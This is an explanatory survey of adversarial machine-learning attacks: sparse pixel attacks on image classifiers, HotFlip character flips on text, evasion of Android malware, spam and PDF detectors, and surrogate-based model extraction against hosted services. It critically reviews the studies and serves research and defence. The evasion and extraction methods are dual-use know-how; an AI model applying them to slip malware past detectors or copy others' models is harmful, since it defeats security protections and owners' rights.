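No one knows λ for a large network, so the researchers measured the errors directly. They paused a search for adversarial examples partway through, tried adding each possible pixel, and compared the true change in the margin with the predicted one. The correlation was only 0.10 to 0.28 on nine CIFAR-10 models hardened against attack, and between −0.21 and 0.04 on five ImageNet models. On two hardened ImageNet models, changing the top 0.1% of pixels should have lowered the margin by 0.07 to 0.08 on average, but it raised the margin by 0.02 to 0.05. The pixels with the largest gradients were also the ones whose gradients changed most.

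Interactions seem to matter less than the example with c and d suggests. When the researchers swapped one changed pixel for another, the effect was almost exactly the sum of the two separate effects, with correlations of 0.95 to 1.00. The test covered only two pixels at a time, so larger groups might still interact.

A weak ranking can also be useful. On the nine hardened CIFAR-10 models, swaps that used the gradient to choose pixels and colours improved the attack 2.9 to 10.8 times as often as random swaps early in the search, and 2.1 to 4.6 times as often later on. The gradient was much better at identifying which changes to undo than which new ones to make. On four hardened ImageNet models, the rank correlation between predicted and true effects was 0.63 to 0.65 for restoring a changed pixel, but no more than 0.12 for changing a new one.

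### Starting with every pixel and removing the least useful

Carlini and Wagner's L0 attack, published a decade earlier, relies on this more reliable ranking. JSMA starts with no changed pixels and adds them, whereas this attack starts with permission to change every pixel and takes that permission away:

1. Run an L2 attack that may change any pixel still on the allowed list. This yields an adversarial example with a change δ.
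2. Compute the gradient g of the attack's objective at that example.
3. Multiply gᵢ by δᵢ for each pixel, which estimates how much that pixel's change contributes.
4. Return the pixel that contributes least to its original value and take it off the list.
5. Repeat until the L2 attack fails, then keep the last success.

A pixel's estimated effect is a better guide to whether to remove it than the size of its change, δᵢ. When Carlini and Wagner removed the pixel with the smallest δᵢ instead, their attack changed 1.5 times as many pixels. Each round starts from the previous solution, which saves a lot of computation.

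They compared the attack with two versions of JSMA, one using logits and one using the final probabilities. All three attacks were targeted, and the table gives the average number of changes each made when the target was the easiest wrong class, a random one or the hardest.

| Attack | MNIST: easiest / random / hardest | CIFAR-10: easiest / random / hardest |
|---|---|---|
| Carlini and Wagner's L0 attack | 8.5 / 16 / 33 | 5.9 / 13 / 24 |
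| JSMA with logits | 20 / 56 / 180 | 20 / 58 / 150 |
| JSMA with probabilities | 17 / 45 / 100 | 25 / 110 / 240 |

Every attack succeeded every time, except JSMA with logits, which reached the hardest MNIST class in 98% of cases. The attacks could change any number of pixels, so the successes include examples that alter a quarter of a digit's pixels.

On ImageNet, Carlini and Wagner's attack always succeeded, while they recorded JSMA as failing on every picture. Inception v3 takes pictures with 299 × 299 × 3 colour values, so JSMA's search over all pairs of values needs about 2³⁶ operations, or 69 billion, in every round. When the search used single values instead, JSMA's success rate dropped sharply. Carlini and Wagner's attack changed an average of 410 pixels for a random target class and 5,200 for the class the model gave the lowest probability.

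In an early experiment, JSMA started from a black image, and people could recognise some of the digits it produced. Carlini and Wagner repeated the experiment with their stronger attack, and none of the digits were recognisable. Most of the strokes JSMA had added evidently weren't needed for the misclassification.

### Which rival classes should count?

In the table, neither logits nor probabilities are clearly better. Using probabilities reduced the number of pixels changed on MNIST but nearly doubled it on CIFAR-10 for a random target. Wiyatno and Xu (2018), in *Maximal Jacobian-based Saliency Map Attack*, found that probabilities did much better on all three image datasets they tested. For the easiest class on MNIST, JSMA needed to change 17.9 pixels with probabilities and 52.0 with logits. The first figure is close to Carlini and Wagner's 17, but the second is far above their 20, and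 the reason is unclear.

A weakness of using logits is that JSMA adds up the derivatives of all the other classes, however unlikely they are. Carlini and Wagner point out that if brightening a pixel raises the target's logit by 10 but also raises the least likely class's logit by 15, JSMA may reject the pixel, even though the model would not have predicted that class anyway.

Combey, Loison and colleagues (2020), in *Probabilistic Jacobian-based Saliency Maps Attacks*, fixed this by weighting each rival's derivative by its probability. The idea comes from the derivative of the logarithm of the target's probability:

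∂ log Fₜ/∂xᵢ = (1 − Fₜ) ∂Zₜ/∂xᵢ − Σ Fₖ ∂Zₖ/∂xᵢ

Here F stands for probabilities, Z for logits, and t for the target class, and the sum runs over the other classes. Weighted JSMA keeps the original score but replaces β, the unweighted sum over those classes, with the weighted sum on the right.

Suppose a pixel raises the target's logit by 10, lowers the leading class's by 5 and raises a very unlikely class's by 15. The unweighted β is −5 + 15 = +10, so JSMA gives the pixel a score of zero. If the leading class has a probability of 0.99 and the unlikely one 0.001, the probability-weighted β is about −4.9 and the score is about 49.

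Taylor JSMA, from the same paper, also multiplies each derivative by how far the pixel can still move, which is 1 − xᵢ when brightening. A pixel at 0.9 can rise by only 0.1, so its slope should count a tenth as much as a black pixel's. A single pixel's score is the product of two factors that each shrink this way, so it falls to a hundredth of its unweighted value. This corrects for the size of the move but not for curvature.

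With a limit of about 112 changed values, the test pictures gave these results:

| Attack | MNIST: success | MNIST: average changes | CIFAR-10: success | CIFAR-10: average changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JSMA | 87.34% | 44.6 | 84.91% | 46.1 |
| Weighted JSMA | 96.98% | 38.1 | 94.99% | 38.8 |
| Taylor JSMA | 98.68% | 35.5 | 96.96% | 37.5 |

JSMA's 87% success rate is well below the 97% reported in its original paper. Combey and colleagues attribute the difference to their network being more accurate. On a less accurate network, JSMA succeeded 96.7% of the time and both new versions succeeded more than 99.5% of the time, so the size of the improvement depends a lot on the network.

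The new versions were also faster, because they needed fewer rounds. Attacking 1,000 MNIST pictures one at a time took 3,964 seconds with JSMA, 3,092 with the weighted version and 2,797 with the Taylor version. When the researchers attacked all 1,000 at once, all three attacks took about 250 seconds, because a batch takes as long as its slowest picture.

### Letting the attack choose the class and direction

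JSMA also requires the attacker to choose a target class and whether to brighten or darken pixels. An attacker who only wants a wrong answer has no reason to fix either in advance. Wiyatno and Xu's maximal JSMA considers every class and both directions in each round, then takes the best pair overall. It can also push the picture away from the correct class, and it records past changes so that it doesn't undo and redo the same one.

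Maximal JSMA reduced the average number of changed pixels from 17.9 to 14.1 on MNIST but raised it from 15.5 to 19.1 on CIFAR-10. Standard JSMA had an advantage in this test because Wiyatno and Xu tried it with every target class and counted only the easiest, while Maximal JSMA needed just one run.

Combey and colleagues added their weights to the untargeted versions and attacked a classifier of German road signs:

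| Untargeted attack | Success | Average changes | Seconds for 1,000 pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| JSMA | 91.35% | 20.7 | 3,604 |
| Taylor JSMA | 96.87% | 15.9 | 660 |
| Maximal JSMA | 98.44% | 19.0 | 7,470 |
| Maximal weighted JSMA | 99.37% | 15.5 | 6,302 |
| Carlini and Wagner's L0 attack | 97.81% | 13.6 | 260,751 |

Carlini and Wagner's attack still changed the pictures least, but it took three days. They had described it as 2 to 10 times slower than a version of JSMA that they had sped up by a factor of 50. Combey and colleagues found a much larger gap, partly because they attacked pictures one at a time. Taylor JSMA looks like the best compromise here for anyone who needs many adversarial examples of small pictures. It still searches over pairs of pixels, so it doesn't solve the problem with large pictures.

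### A smooth count of changed features

Gradient descent can't minimize the number of changed features directly. The count jumps from 0 to 1 as soon as a feature moves and stays at 1 however far it goes, so its slope is zero almost everywhere. Cinà, Villani and colleagues (2024), in *σ-zero*, replaced the count with a smooth approximation:

Σ δᵢ² / (δᵢ² + σ)

With the paper's setting of σ = 0.001, a change of 0.5 counts as 0.996, a change of 0.03 as about 0.47, and a change of 0.001 as 0.001. The attack minimizes the sum of these values, divided by the number of features, plus a loss that is at least 1 while the model is right and 0 once it is wrong. The attack therefore works mostly on fooling the model until it is wrong, and then only on reducing the count of changed features.

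The smooth count alone isn't enough, because it leads the attack to change every feature by a small amount. Each round therefore has a second part that removes small changes:

1. Compute the gradient of the whole objective and scale it so that its largest entry is 1.
2. Take a step against the gradient and clip the picture to valid brightness values.
3. Set every change smaller than a threshold τ back to zero. The threshold starts at 0.3.
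4. Raise τ slightly if the picture now fools the model, and lower it slightly if not.
5. Save the picture if it fools the model with fewer changes than the best so far.

σ-zero's steps shrink over 1,000 rounds. Unlike JSMA, it never makes a final choice of features. It can reset a pixel in one round and change it again in the next, and it can later reduce a large early change.

Cinà and colleagues compared σ-zero with two strong rivals: FMN, which is fast, and BBadv, which starts from a picture the model already misclassifies. The table gives the median number of changed colour values, with seconds per picture in brackets.

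| Model | FMN | BBadv | σ-zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, hardened (Carmon) | 26 (0.59) | 16 (4.68) | 11 (0.73) |
| CIFAR-10, hardened against L1 attacks (Croce) | 52 (0.24) | 34 (5.28) | 32 (0.43) |
| ImageNet, ordinary ResNet-18 | 12 (0.73) | 7 (231.67) | 5 (1.18) |
| ImageNet, hardened (Debenedetti) | 58 (4.28) | 31 (178.06) | 23 (5.72) |

Changing five of the roughly 150,000 colour values was enough to make the ordinary ImageNet model misclassify half the pictures. These attacks are untargeted, meaning any wrong class counts as a success, so the numbers are not comparable with the 410 pixels that Carlini and Wagner had to change to make a model predict a randomly chosen class.

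An L1 budget, which limits the total size of the changes, also encourages sparse attacks, but how sparse they are depends on the algorithm. *Exploring Sparsity and Smoothness of Arbitrary Lp Norms in Adversarial Attacks* (2026) compared a version of PGD with a Frank-Wolfe method, another standard way to optimize within limits. The Frank-Wolfe method changed fewer features on most models, and both methods changed more features on hardened models. *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?* (2026) capped how much of the change could fall on any one feature and found differences between attacks that an ordinary L1 test misses.

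### Ranking directions instead of features

Attackers who don't need a sparse change can use the Jacobian without ranking single features. Singular value decomposition finds patterns of change across many pixels. The first right singular vector is the pattern that changes a linear model's outputs most for a given L2 size. Khrulkov and Oseledets (2017), in *Art of singular vectors and universal adversarial perturbations*, applied a related method to the Jacobians of hidden layers. Using only 64 pictures, they built a single pattern that fooled a network on more than 60% of 50,000 pictures. *Adversarial Training is a Form of Data-dependent Operator Norm Regularization* (2019) found that the changes made by repeated gradient attacks aligned closely with the leading singular vectors, even though those attacks never compute them.

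*Adversarial Perturbations Are Formed by Iteratively Learning Linear Combinations...* (Paniagua, Savadikar and Wu, 2025) presents RisingAttacK, which uses singular vectors for a harder goal, where the attacker chooses the model's top K answers and their order. For example, the attacker may want the model to rank "car" first, "tree" second and "table" third for a picture of a cat.

Each requirement, such as "car above tree", involves the difference between two logits. The gradients of these differences form the rows of a matrix called the adversarial Jacobian. JSMA adds all the rival classes together, whereas this matrix keeps the requirements separate. To save computation, the method keeps 6K + 1 values instead of all thousand logits, so a single target needs 7 values and 6 requirements. It then repeats four steps, 30 or 60 times in the experiments:

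1. Treat the network as linear around the current picture and compute the adversarial Jacobian.
2. Find its right singular vectors.
3. Solve a small optimization problem for the combination of those vectors with the smallest L2 size that should meet every requirement.
4. Cap the largest 0.5% of the changes, apply the result, and return to step 1.

The method first looks for the smallest change from the current picture, which gets it to the desired ranking quickly. It then looks for the smallest change from the original picture, to reduce the total change. Step 4 has a cap because a few pixels tended to receive extreme changes. Paniagua and colleagues suspect that the linear approximation is poor at those pixels, which fits the later finding that the pixels with the largest gradients are the least predictable.

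The singular vectors span the same space as the gradients in the matrix, so they provide convenient axes but no extra information. The paper's derivation multiplies both sides of a list of inequalities by an orthogonal matrix, which doesn't always preserve them, so the small problem is not strictly equivalent to the original.

The method works well all the same, though not everywhere. With 60 steps on ResNet-50, it produced a chosen top 30 for 66.4% of attempts, against 20.8% for QuadAttacK, the team's previous method. With one target, both succeeded more than 99.9% of the time, but the average L2 change was 0.61 for RisingAttacK and 1.44 for QuadAttacK. (The paper's tables have the L1 and L2 headings the wrong way round, since an L1 size can't be smaller than the L2 size of the same change.)

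On ViT-B, a transformer, RisingAttacK placed five chosen classes in order in only 57.1% of attempts, compared with 99.8% for QuadAttacK. The paper's claim that RisingAttacK is consistently better is based on a combined score, which multiplies the ratio of success rates by the average ratio of sizes. RisingAttacK wins on that score here because its changes were smaller. However, the sizes come only from successful attempts, so RisingAttacK's changes may be smaller because it succeeded on easier pictures.

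### Checking each move against the model

*Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* uses its measurements to argue for suggesting changes with the gradient but running the model before accepting them. Its attack, GRS, starts with k random pixels and swaps some of them for others in each step. It strongly favours dropping pixels that seem to contribute little, and more mildly favours adding pixels with high predicted gains. It sets each colour value of a new pixel to its minimum or maximum, depending on the sign of the gradient. GRS keeps the swap only if running the model shows that the margin has fallen. Otherwise, it avoids proposing the same pixels again until another swap succeeds.

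The researchers gave each attack a fixed number of pixels and 10,000 steps or queries. The table gives the share of all pictures that the model still classified correctly, so lower is better for the attacker. Sparse-PGD follows the gradient without checking whether each step helps, while Sparse-RS makes random swaps and keeps those that help the attack. The ensemble runs Sparse-RS and two versions of Sparse-PGD.

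| Model and number of pixels | GreedyPixel | σ-zero | Sparse-PGD (better version) | Sparse-RS | Ensemble | GRS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ordinary, 5 | 61.1% | 26.7% | 8.7% | 6.8% | 5.7% | 6.0% |
| CIFAR-10, hardened (Gowal), 20 | 49.3% | 23.3% | 9.4% | 7.2% | 6.3% | 4.6% |
| ImageNet, ordinary, 50 | 42.2% | 5.7% | 3.7% | 5.3% | 2.6% | 3.3% |
| ImageNet, hardened (XCiT), 50 | 58.6% | 37.2% | 30.5% | 40.3% | 28.4% | 26.4% |

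*GreedyPixel* (2025) describes an attack that ranks pixels using a surrogate model's gradients, then tests changes on the target model one pixel at a time. The attack never revises the ranking, which probably explains much of its poor performance here.

The weak results for σ-zero are more surprising, since Cinà and colleagues had found it better than Sparse-PGD and Sparse-RS in 17 of 18 comparisons. Their tests counted each colour value separately and gave the attacks far fewer steps. GRS and competing attacks count whole pixels, so changing all three colour values in a pixel uses no more of the budget than changing one. The choice of attack therefore depends partly on which count the budget uses.

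In GRS, checking each swap before accepting it mattered more than using the gradient. When GRS accepted every swap, the share of images that survived the attack rose by 9.1 to 29.2 percentage points. Removing the gradient from an early version of GRS raised that share by only 1.3 to 5.9 points on five CIFAR-10 models. The gradient comparison used equal numbers of steps, but a step with a gradient takes about three times as much computation as one without.

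### Apps and text

Many inputs, unlike pixels, have only two settings or must keep working after the change. In a malware detector for Android, for example, a feature might be 1 if an app requests access to the camera and 0 if it doesn't. In 2016 Kathrin Grosse and others adapted JSMA to attack such a detector. Their attack only turns 0s into 1s, because removing something could break the malware, and it adds entries only to the manifest, the file in which an app declares its permissions and components. In each round it adds the allowed feature with the steepest slope towards "harmless", then recomputes the slopes. Every change moves a feature across its whole range, and the slope is least reliable for changes that large.

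HotFlip, which Javid Ebrahimi and others published in 2018, ranks changes to the characters in a text. The classifier represents each character as a list of 0s with a single 1 marking the character. Replacing one character with another turns one entry off and another on, so the estimated change in the loss is the slope for the new entry minus the slope for the old one. If the slopes at some position are 0.2 for "o", 0.9 for "u" and −0.1 for "e", replacing "o" with "u" should raise the loss by 0.7, and replacing it with "e" should lower it by 0.3. One run of backpropagation gives the estimates for every possible replacement in the text. HotFlip can also keep several partly altered texts at once, which reduces the risk that one bad early choice spoils the attack. Other researchers later used gradients in the same way to rank tokens for language-model prompts.

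## How does an attacker build a surrogate from a model's answers?

An attacker can estimate a target model's gradients from its answers, even when it returns only labels. If the target is linear, the attacker can work them out almost exactly. A neural network's gradients vary from one input to the next, so attackers usually train a second network on the target's answers and use that network's gradients instead.

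### Spam filters and PDF files

Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Adversarial Learning*, gave a procedure for linear classifiers. A simplified version works on the toy classifier, whose score is 2a − b + 0.5c. The attacker starts from the input (0.4, 0.5, 0.2), where the answer is "yes", and moves one feature at a time, with the other two held fixed, until the answer changes. This takes a fall of 0.2 in a, a rise of 0.4 in b, or a fall of 0.8 in c. A feature with half the weight has to move twice as far, so the sizes of the weights are in the ratio 4 : 2 : 1, and the directions of the moves give their signs. The attacker can find each distance in a few queries by repeatedly halving the interval that contains the boundary.

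Spam filters are harder because their features are usually words that a message either contains or doesn't, so the attacker can't change a feature gradually. Lowd and Meek proved that even finding out whether a given word can ever change the filter's answer is NP-complete, so nobody expects a fast method that always works. They instead used a search that starts from a legitimate message and edits it towards the spam message, checking each edit with the filter. The final message differs from the spam message by at most twice as many words as necessary to get past the filter.

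They tested the search on two filters trained on 500,000 Hotmail messages. The median result changed 10 to 34 words, depending on the filter and the attacker's word list, and was at most 17% worse than the optimum. The median number of queries ranged from 9,000 to 261,000. These figures exclude the 16% to 28% of runs in which the search never found a first useful word.

In *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (2017, first published in 2013), Biggio, Corona and colleagues trained surrogates for detectors of malicious PDF files. The detectors counted how often each keyword appeared in a file. The attacker could add keywords but not remove them, since removing parts of a PDF can break it. Each detector learned from 500 files. The attacker knew the features and the type of classifier, and trained a surrogate of that type on 100 other files, using the detector's answers as labels.

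An attacker with full knowledge of a linear target almost always escaped detection by adding 5 to 10 keywords, and one with only the surrogate succeeded slightly less often. The attacker mainly needed the 100 files, and querying the target for their labels contributed little. The target labelled nearly all the files correctly, so surrogates trained on the true labels did about as well.

Biggio and colleagues also pointed out that a surrogate is unreliable on inputs unlike its training data, so following its gradient may produce a file that the surrogate classifies as harmless but the target does not. They modified the attack to favor files similar to known harmless ones. This helped against neural networks and some classifiers with curved decision boundaries, but it slowed the attack on linear classifiers. Another remedy is to query the target on the unfamiliar inputs and train the surrogate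 on the answers.

### Growing a training set from a few seeds

Papernot and colleagues built their attack on that second idea. They assumed an attacker who has no large set of labelled data and sees only labels, but knows roughly what the target does. The attacker proceeds as follows:

1. Collect a small set of typical inputs, the seeds. For digits, ten pictures of each digit are enough.
2. Choose a design for the surrogate that suits the task, such as a convolutional network for pictures.
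3. Send the inputs to the target and record its labels.
4. Train the surrogate from scratch on all the labelled inputs.
5. Create one new input from each existing input, using the surrogate's Jacobian.
6. Return to step 3 with the enlarged set, and stop after a fixed number of rounds.

The attacker then runs FGSM or JSMA on the finished surrogate and sends the results to the target.

Step 5, called Jacobian-based data augmentation, turns each input x into

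x + λ sign(J[O(x)])

O(x) is the target's label for x, and J[O(x)] is the row of the surrogate's Jacobian for that class. λ is the step size, usually 0.1 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1. Adding the new inputs to the old ones doubles the size of the set.

Adding the sign of this row raises the surrogate's output for the class the target chose, so the new point usually lies farther from the boundary. *PRADA* (Juuti, Szyller and colleagues, 2018), a study of how to steal models and detect the theft, mistakenly describes this step as identical to FGSM, which would move the point towards the boundary.

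Suppose the surrogate has learned the right signs for the toy classifier's three slopes. With λ at 0.1, the input (0.4, 0.5, 0.2) becomes (0.5, 0.4, 0.3), and the target's score rises from 0.4 to 0.75. With λ at −0.1, the input becomes (0.3, 0.6, 0.1), and the score falls to 0.05. Another step of −0.1 gives (0.2, 0.7, 0), where the score is −0.3 and the answer changes to "no". The attacker sees only the answers, not the scores, but now knows that the boundary runs between the last two points.

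Papernot and colleagues got better surrogates by alternating between the two directions. In round ρ, the step size is

λ × (−1)^⌊ρ/τ⌋

where the brackets mean rounding down. If τ is 3, the step is 0.1 in rounds 0, 1 and 2, then −0.1 in rounds 3, 4 and 5, and so on. They suggest that this helps because pixels that keep moving the same way soon reach pure black or white and can go no further. The toy example suggests another possible reason, which is that the negative steps explore the side where the boundary lies.

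Raising the step size λ from 0.1 to 0.3 hardly changed the surrogate's accuracy, but it cut the share of adversarial examples that fooled the target from 22.35% to 10.82% at an ε of 0.25.

### Why not query at random?

An attacker could copy the target by querying every possible input, but for digits that would take 256⁷⁸⁴ queries, so the attacker has to choose which inputs to query. Papernot and colleagues tried choosing them with Gaussian noise, but the surrogates failed to learn from the answers, probably because noise looks nothing like the inputs the target was built for. Augmented inputs begin as real digits and change by at most 0.1 per pixel in each round, so they stay closer to the pictures the attacker wants to alter.

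Ordinary pictures, used as queries, may not show which features the target uses. Suppose the toy inputs had a fourth feature, d, that equaled a in all real data and that the target ignored. A surrogate that relied on d instead of a would classify real inputs perfectly, but its gradient would lead the attacker to change d, which has no effect on the target. Augmentation can expose this error. The attacker follows the surrogate's slopes and changes d alone, and the target's answers stay the same where the surrogate's would change.

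The attacker therefore cares more about matching the target's decision boundary than about the surrogate's accuracy. The surrogate only has to show which way to push an input so that it crosses that boundary, and a surrogate that misreads many digits may still do this well.

The evidence on whether a surrogate's accuracy matters is mixed, however. Papernot and colleagues saw no strong correlation between a surrogate's accuracy and the success of its examples, based on road-sign tests in which a surrogate with 60% accuracy did about as well as two with 71%. But in their tests on digits, more accurate surrogates tended to produce more successful examples. They trained surrogates of nine different designs, with accuracies between 69% and 83%, and the examples fooled the target between 43% and 76% of the time at an ε of 0.4. The correlation between accuracy and success rate is about 0.88, and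 still about 0.81 without the surrogate that copied the target's design. The three networks without convolutional layers had the three lowest success rates.

Juuti and colleagues found that the two goals can require different choices. Labels were enough to train an accurate surrogate, but class probabilities made its adversarial examples work better on the target. Using the target's own design also helped the examples, while a more complex design could raise accuracy. The original attack used a fixed learning rate and 10 passes over the data per round. Juuti and colleagues searched over learning rates and tried between 10 and 320 passes. This tuning and new ways of generating queries together raised the success rate of the examples by up to 29 to 44 percentage points over earlier attacks.

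### Counting the queries

An attacker who starts with n seeds has n × 2^ρ labelled inputs after ρ rounds of doubling. With 100 seeds, the attacker therefore needs 6,400 queries for six rounds and 102,400 for ten.

To slow this growth, Papernot and colleagues used reservoir sampling, a way of picking a fixed number of items at random from a list of any length. The attacker doubles the set for the first few rounds, then augments only a random selection in each later round. With three rounds of doubling and 400 new points in each of the next seven, the total is

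100 × 2³ + 400 × 7 = 800 + 2,800 = 3,600

instead of 102,400. A companion paper, *Transferability in Machine Learning* (2016), uses the same sampling and the same formula.

The next table shows how often a neural-network surrogate gave the same label as the target on test digits after nine rounds. The formula gives 51,200 queries for nine rounds without sampling and 3,200 with it.

| Type of target | Fixed step | Alternating step | Alternating step and sampling |
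|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network | 78.01% | 89.28% | 82.90% |
| Logistic regression | 82.17% | 89.16% | 83.33% |
| Support vector machine | 79.68% | 83.79% | 77.22% |
| Decision tree | 62.75% | 61.10% | 48.62% |
| Nearest neighbours | 81.83% | 85.67% | 82.46% |

The attack needs a gradient only from the surrogate, so the target can be a decision tree, which has none. The surrogate matched the tree poorly, though, perhaps because a tree's output jumps from one value to another. A surrogate with both refinements beat one with neither for three of these targets, but not for the support vector machine or the decision tree, although the paper states the advantage without these exceptions.

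Imitating a model takes far fewer queries than recovering it exactly. Papernot and colleagues note that an earlier attack by Florian Tramèr and others used 108,200 queries to recover the 2,225 parameters of a small network. The Papernot team's own surrogates had more than 100,000 parameters and needed about 2,000 queries, but such surrogates are not guaranteed to match the target closely.

### Attacks on hosted models

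The main test used MetaMind, a company that trained and hosted models for its customers. Papernot and colleagues uploaded 50,000 MNIST digits, and after 36 hours the service had trained a network with 94.97% accuracy. The researchers could not see the network's design or parameters and received only the labels it assigned to their inputs.

Papernot et al. trained one surrogate from 150 pictures in the MNIST test set and another from 100 digits that they drew on a laptop trackpad. After six rounds, the surrogates classified 81.20% and 67.00% of test digits correctly. They then used each surrogate to alter 10,000 test pictures with FGSM at an ε of 0.3. MetaMind's network misclassified 84.24% of the pictures made with the MNIST surrogate and 78.72% of those made with the trackpad surrogate. The trackpad result shows that the attack can work without seeds from the same collection as the target's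 training data.

For the road signs, the team trained the target on its own computers with 35,000 pictures of 43 kinds of German sign. The surrogates began with 500 or 1,000 seeds. At an ε of 0.3, the target misclassified between 64.24% and 69.03% of the altered signs, while the surrogate used to make them misclassified at least 98.98%. Six rounds of doubling turn 500 seeds into 32,000 queries and 1,000 seeds into 64,000. Because 64,000 exceeds the size of the target's training set, the method saved the attacker the work of collecting and labelling pictures but did not reduce the number of labels needed.

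Amazon and Google also offered services that trained models on a customer's data. Both produced digit classifiers with about 92% accuracy. Amazon's service returned probabilities as well as labels, but the researchers used only the labels. The table gives the share of 10,000 altered digits that each target misclassified, again at an ε of 0.3, for two kinds of surrogate started from 100 seeds.

| Queries | Amazon: neural surrogate | Amazon: logistic surrogate | Google: neural surrogate | Google: logistic surrogate |
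|---|---|---|---|---|
| 800 | 87.44% | 96.19% | 84.50% | 88.94% |
| 2,000, with both refinements | 95.68% | 95.83% | 91.57% | 97.72% |
| 6,400 | 96.78% | 96.43% | 97.17% | 92.05% |

Amazon's documentation showed that its model was a logistic regression. A logistic surrogate probably did so well after only 800 queries because it had the same form as the target and few parameters to learn. The researchers could not find out what method Google used.

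These were real services with hidden models, and nobody had done this before. But the researchers attacked models they had the services train for them, in their own accounts, on a public set of digits. No company had built these models for its own use or tried to protect them. Most of the tests also used MNIST, which has small images, few classes and plain black backgrounds. The results therefore show that an attacker can succeed without the parameters or the training data, but not how well the method would work on a large commercial model.

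The size of the changes is a further problem. An ε of 0.3 lets every pixel of a digit move by almost a third of the range from black to white. In a separate test on a target trained by the researchers, the same kind of surrogate succeeded 22.35% of the time at an ε of 0.25 and 85.22% at 0.5, so the results depend heavily on this setting. (The road-sign pictures were on a different scale, in units of their standard deviation, so their 0.3 is not comparable.)

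The paper doesn't report how often the target fails when random noise of the same size is added, which is an obvious check with changes this large. It does compare the signs of the surrogate's and the target's gradients with random signs, but that doesn't show how random changes affect the target. As ε grew, MetaMind's network labelled most of the altered digits as 4 or 8, which might partly be how it responds to any large change. The rates also include pictures that the targets misclassified before the attack, about 5% for MetaMind and 8% for Amazon and Google.

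Noise is still unlikely to explain most of the success, since random signs move a linear model's score far less than the right signs do. In the paper's own comparisons at an ε of 0.4, the success rate ranged from 43% to 76% depending on the surrogate, even though the pictures could be changed by the same amount in each case. So the direction of the change clearly mattered, but without a control we can't tell how much of the 84% depended on it.

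In the team's comparison, JSMA gave similar results to FGSM, provided it also made large changes. The researchers made JSMA continue after it had fooled the surrogate, until it had changed a fixed share of the pixels. Changing 7.14% of them fooled the target 14.70% of the time on average, and changing 28.57% fooled it 55.53% of the time. JSMA had needed to change only about 4% of the pixels on average when it attacked a network directly.

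### Better sources of queries

Security researchers use the term "model extraction" for copying a model through its answers. The attacker may want a free replacement for a paid service, but can also use the copy as a surrogate. Much of the later work on extraction concerns where to get the queries.

An attacker can query the target with public pictures. *Stabilizing Data-Free Model Extraction* (2025) notes that early work showed this can copy a target even when the pictures are unrelated to its task. The attacker can also use a generator, a second network that produces pictures for the target to label. The attacker trains the generator to produce pictures that the surrogate and the target label differently, since the surrogate learns most from those.

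Training such a generator normally requires gradients that pass through the target, which a black-box attacker doesn't have. The attacker can estimate them from the target's scores, but this takes many queries. Another method uses fewer queries by training several surrogates, then training the generator to produce pictures on which their predictions differ. The attacker can compute all the necessary gradients from the surrogates and needs the target only for labels. The generator's pictures still keep changing in character during the attack, which makes the surrogate's training unstable. *Stabilizing Data-Free Model Extraction* addresses this problem.

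In *Explore the vulnerability of black-box models via diffusion models* (2025), Shi, Zhang and colleagues replaced the generator with a public image service. The attacker asks the service for "a photo of a" followed by a class name, and trains the surrogate on the pictures without querying the target. The attacker then sends some of the pictures to the target, once each, and trains the surrogate further on the labels it returns.

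On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, the surrogate reached 80.6% accuracy before the first query and 87.86% after 200,000 queries, against about 93% for the target. Most of its accuracy therefore came from the image service and the names of the classes. With 5,000 queries, five methods that train their own generators reached 10% to 13% on the same task, barely better than guessing among ten classes. The comparison favours the image service, which had already learned from a huge number of real photographs, while the other methods had to learn what pictures look like during the attack.

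The surrogates also produced better adversarial examples. The next table shows how often untargeted examples fooled a CIFAR-10 target that returned only labels, when the attacker was allowed 150,000 queries.

| Source of the surrogate | FGSM | Repeated small steps |
|---|---|---|
| JPBA (apparently the attack of Papernot and colleagues) | 7.48% | 10.76% |
| Knockoff, an early extraction method | 6.31% | 9.47% |
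| DFME, with a trained generator | 14.78% | 19.54% |
| TEBA, a more recent method | 33.17% | 55.43% |
| Pictures from an image service | 63.54% | 70.79% |

If JPBA is the 2016 attack, its success on digits did not carry over to small photographs, even with far more queries. But Shi and colleagues report some surprising figures for the new method, such as a rate of 70.72% for targeted examples made with repeated steps. That is almost the same as for untargeted ones, although reaching a chosen class is normally much harder.

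### A new surrogate for every picture

All these attackers try to imitate the target across its whole task. Chistyakova and Pautov (2026), in *Contract And Conquer*, build a surrogate that needs to be right only around one picture. Their attack works as follows:

1. Draw 10,000 pictures from a separate collection and keep the 299 most similar to the picture under attack. With that picture itself, this makes a starting set of 300.
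2. Get the target's label for each picture in the set.
3. Train a small network on the set until it reproduces every label with some confidence.
4. Attack this surrogate with three steps of MI-FGSM, a version of repeated FGSM that carries over part of each step's direction to the next. The search may change each colour value by up to 0.125.
5. Send the result to the target. If the target gives the same wrong answer as the surrogate, the attack has succeeded.
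6. Otherwise, add the picture and the target's label to the training set. Limit the next search to a smaller region around the failed picture, then return to step 3.

The region in step 6 extends from the latest attempt by 0.99 times the distance between that attempt and the previous one. The search also stays within the original limit of 0.125.

The tests used 100 ImageNet photographs that the target classified correctly and allowed 500 queries per photograph. The targets were ResNet-50, a convolutional network, and ViT-B, a transformer.

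| Target | Answers returned | Success | Average queries | Average largest change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | Labels | 100% | 488 | 0.153 |
| ViT-B | Labels | 100% | 489 | 0.165 |
| ResNet-50 | Scores | 100% | 490 | 0.122 |
| ViT-B | Scores | 100% | 489 | 0.144 |

The attack's largest changes were smaller on average than those of the query-only attacks in the same tests. Its 490 queries include 300 for the starting set and any made after it first fooled the target. After a success, the attack starts again with a smaller limit on the changes, to find a subtler example, until it has nearly used up its 500 queries. The paper does not report how many queries the first success took.

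The sizes of the changes are harder to explain, because three of the four averages exceed 0.125, which is impossible if every example stayed within that limit. The 100% success rate therefore can't be for changes of at most 0.125. An average of 0.153 is about 39 steps on the brightness scale of 0 to 255, more than twice the 16 that most studies of transfer allow.

Altering many pictures with local surrogates also takes many queries and repeated training. The attack on Amazon's model used 800 queries to train one surrogate, which it then used to alter 10,000 digits. *Contract And Conquer* uses nearly 500 queries for each photograph and retrains its surrogate in every round.

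### Does the guarantee hold?

Chistyakova and Pautov present their attack as one that provably finds an adversarial example within a fixed number of rounds. The proof uses four quantities:

- R is the original limit on the change, here 0.125.
- q is the factor by which the search region shrinks, here 0.99.
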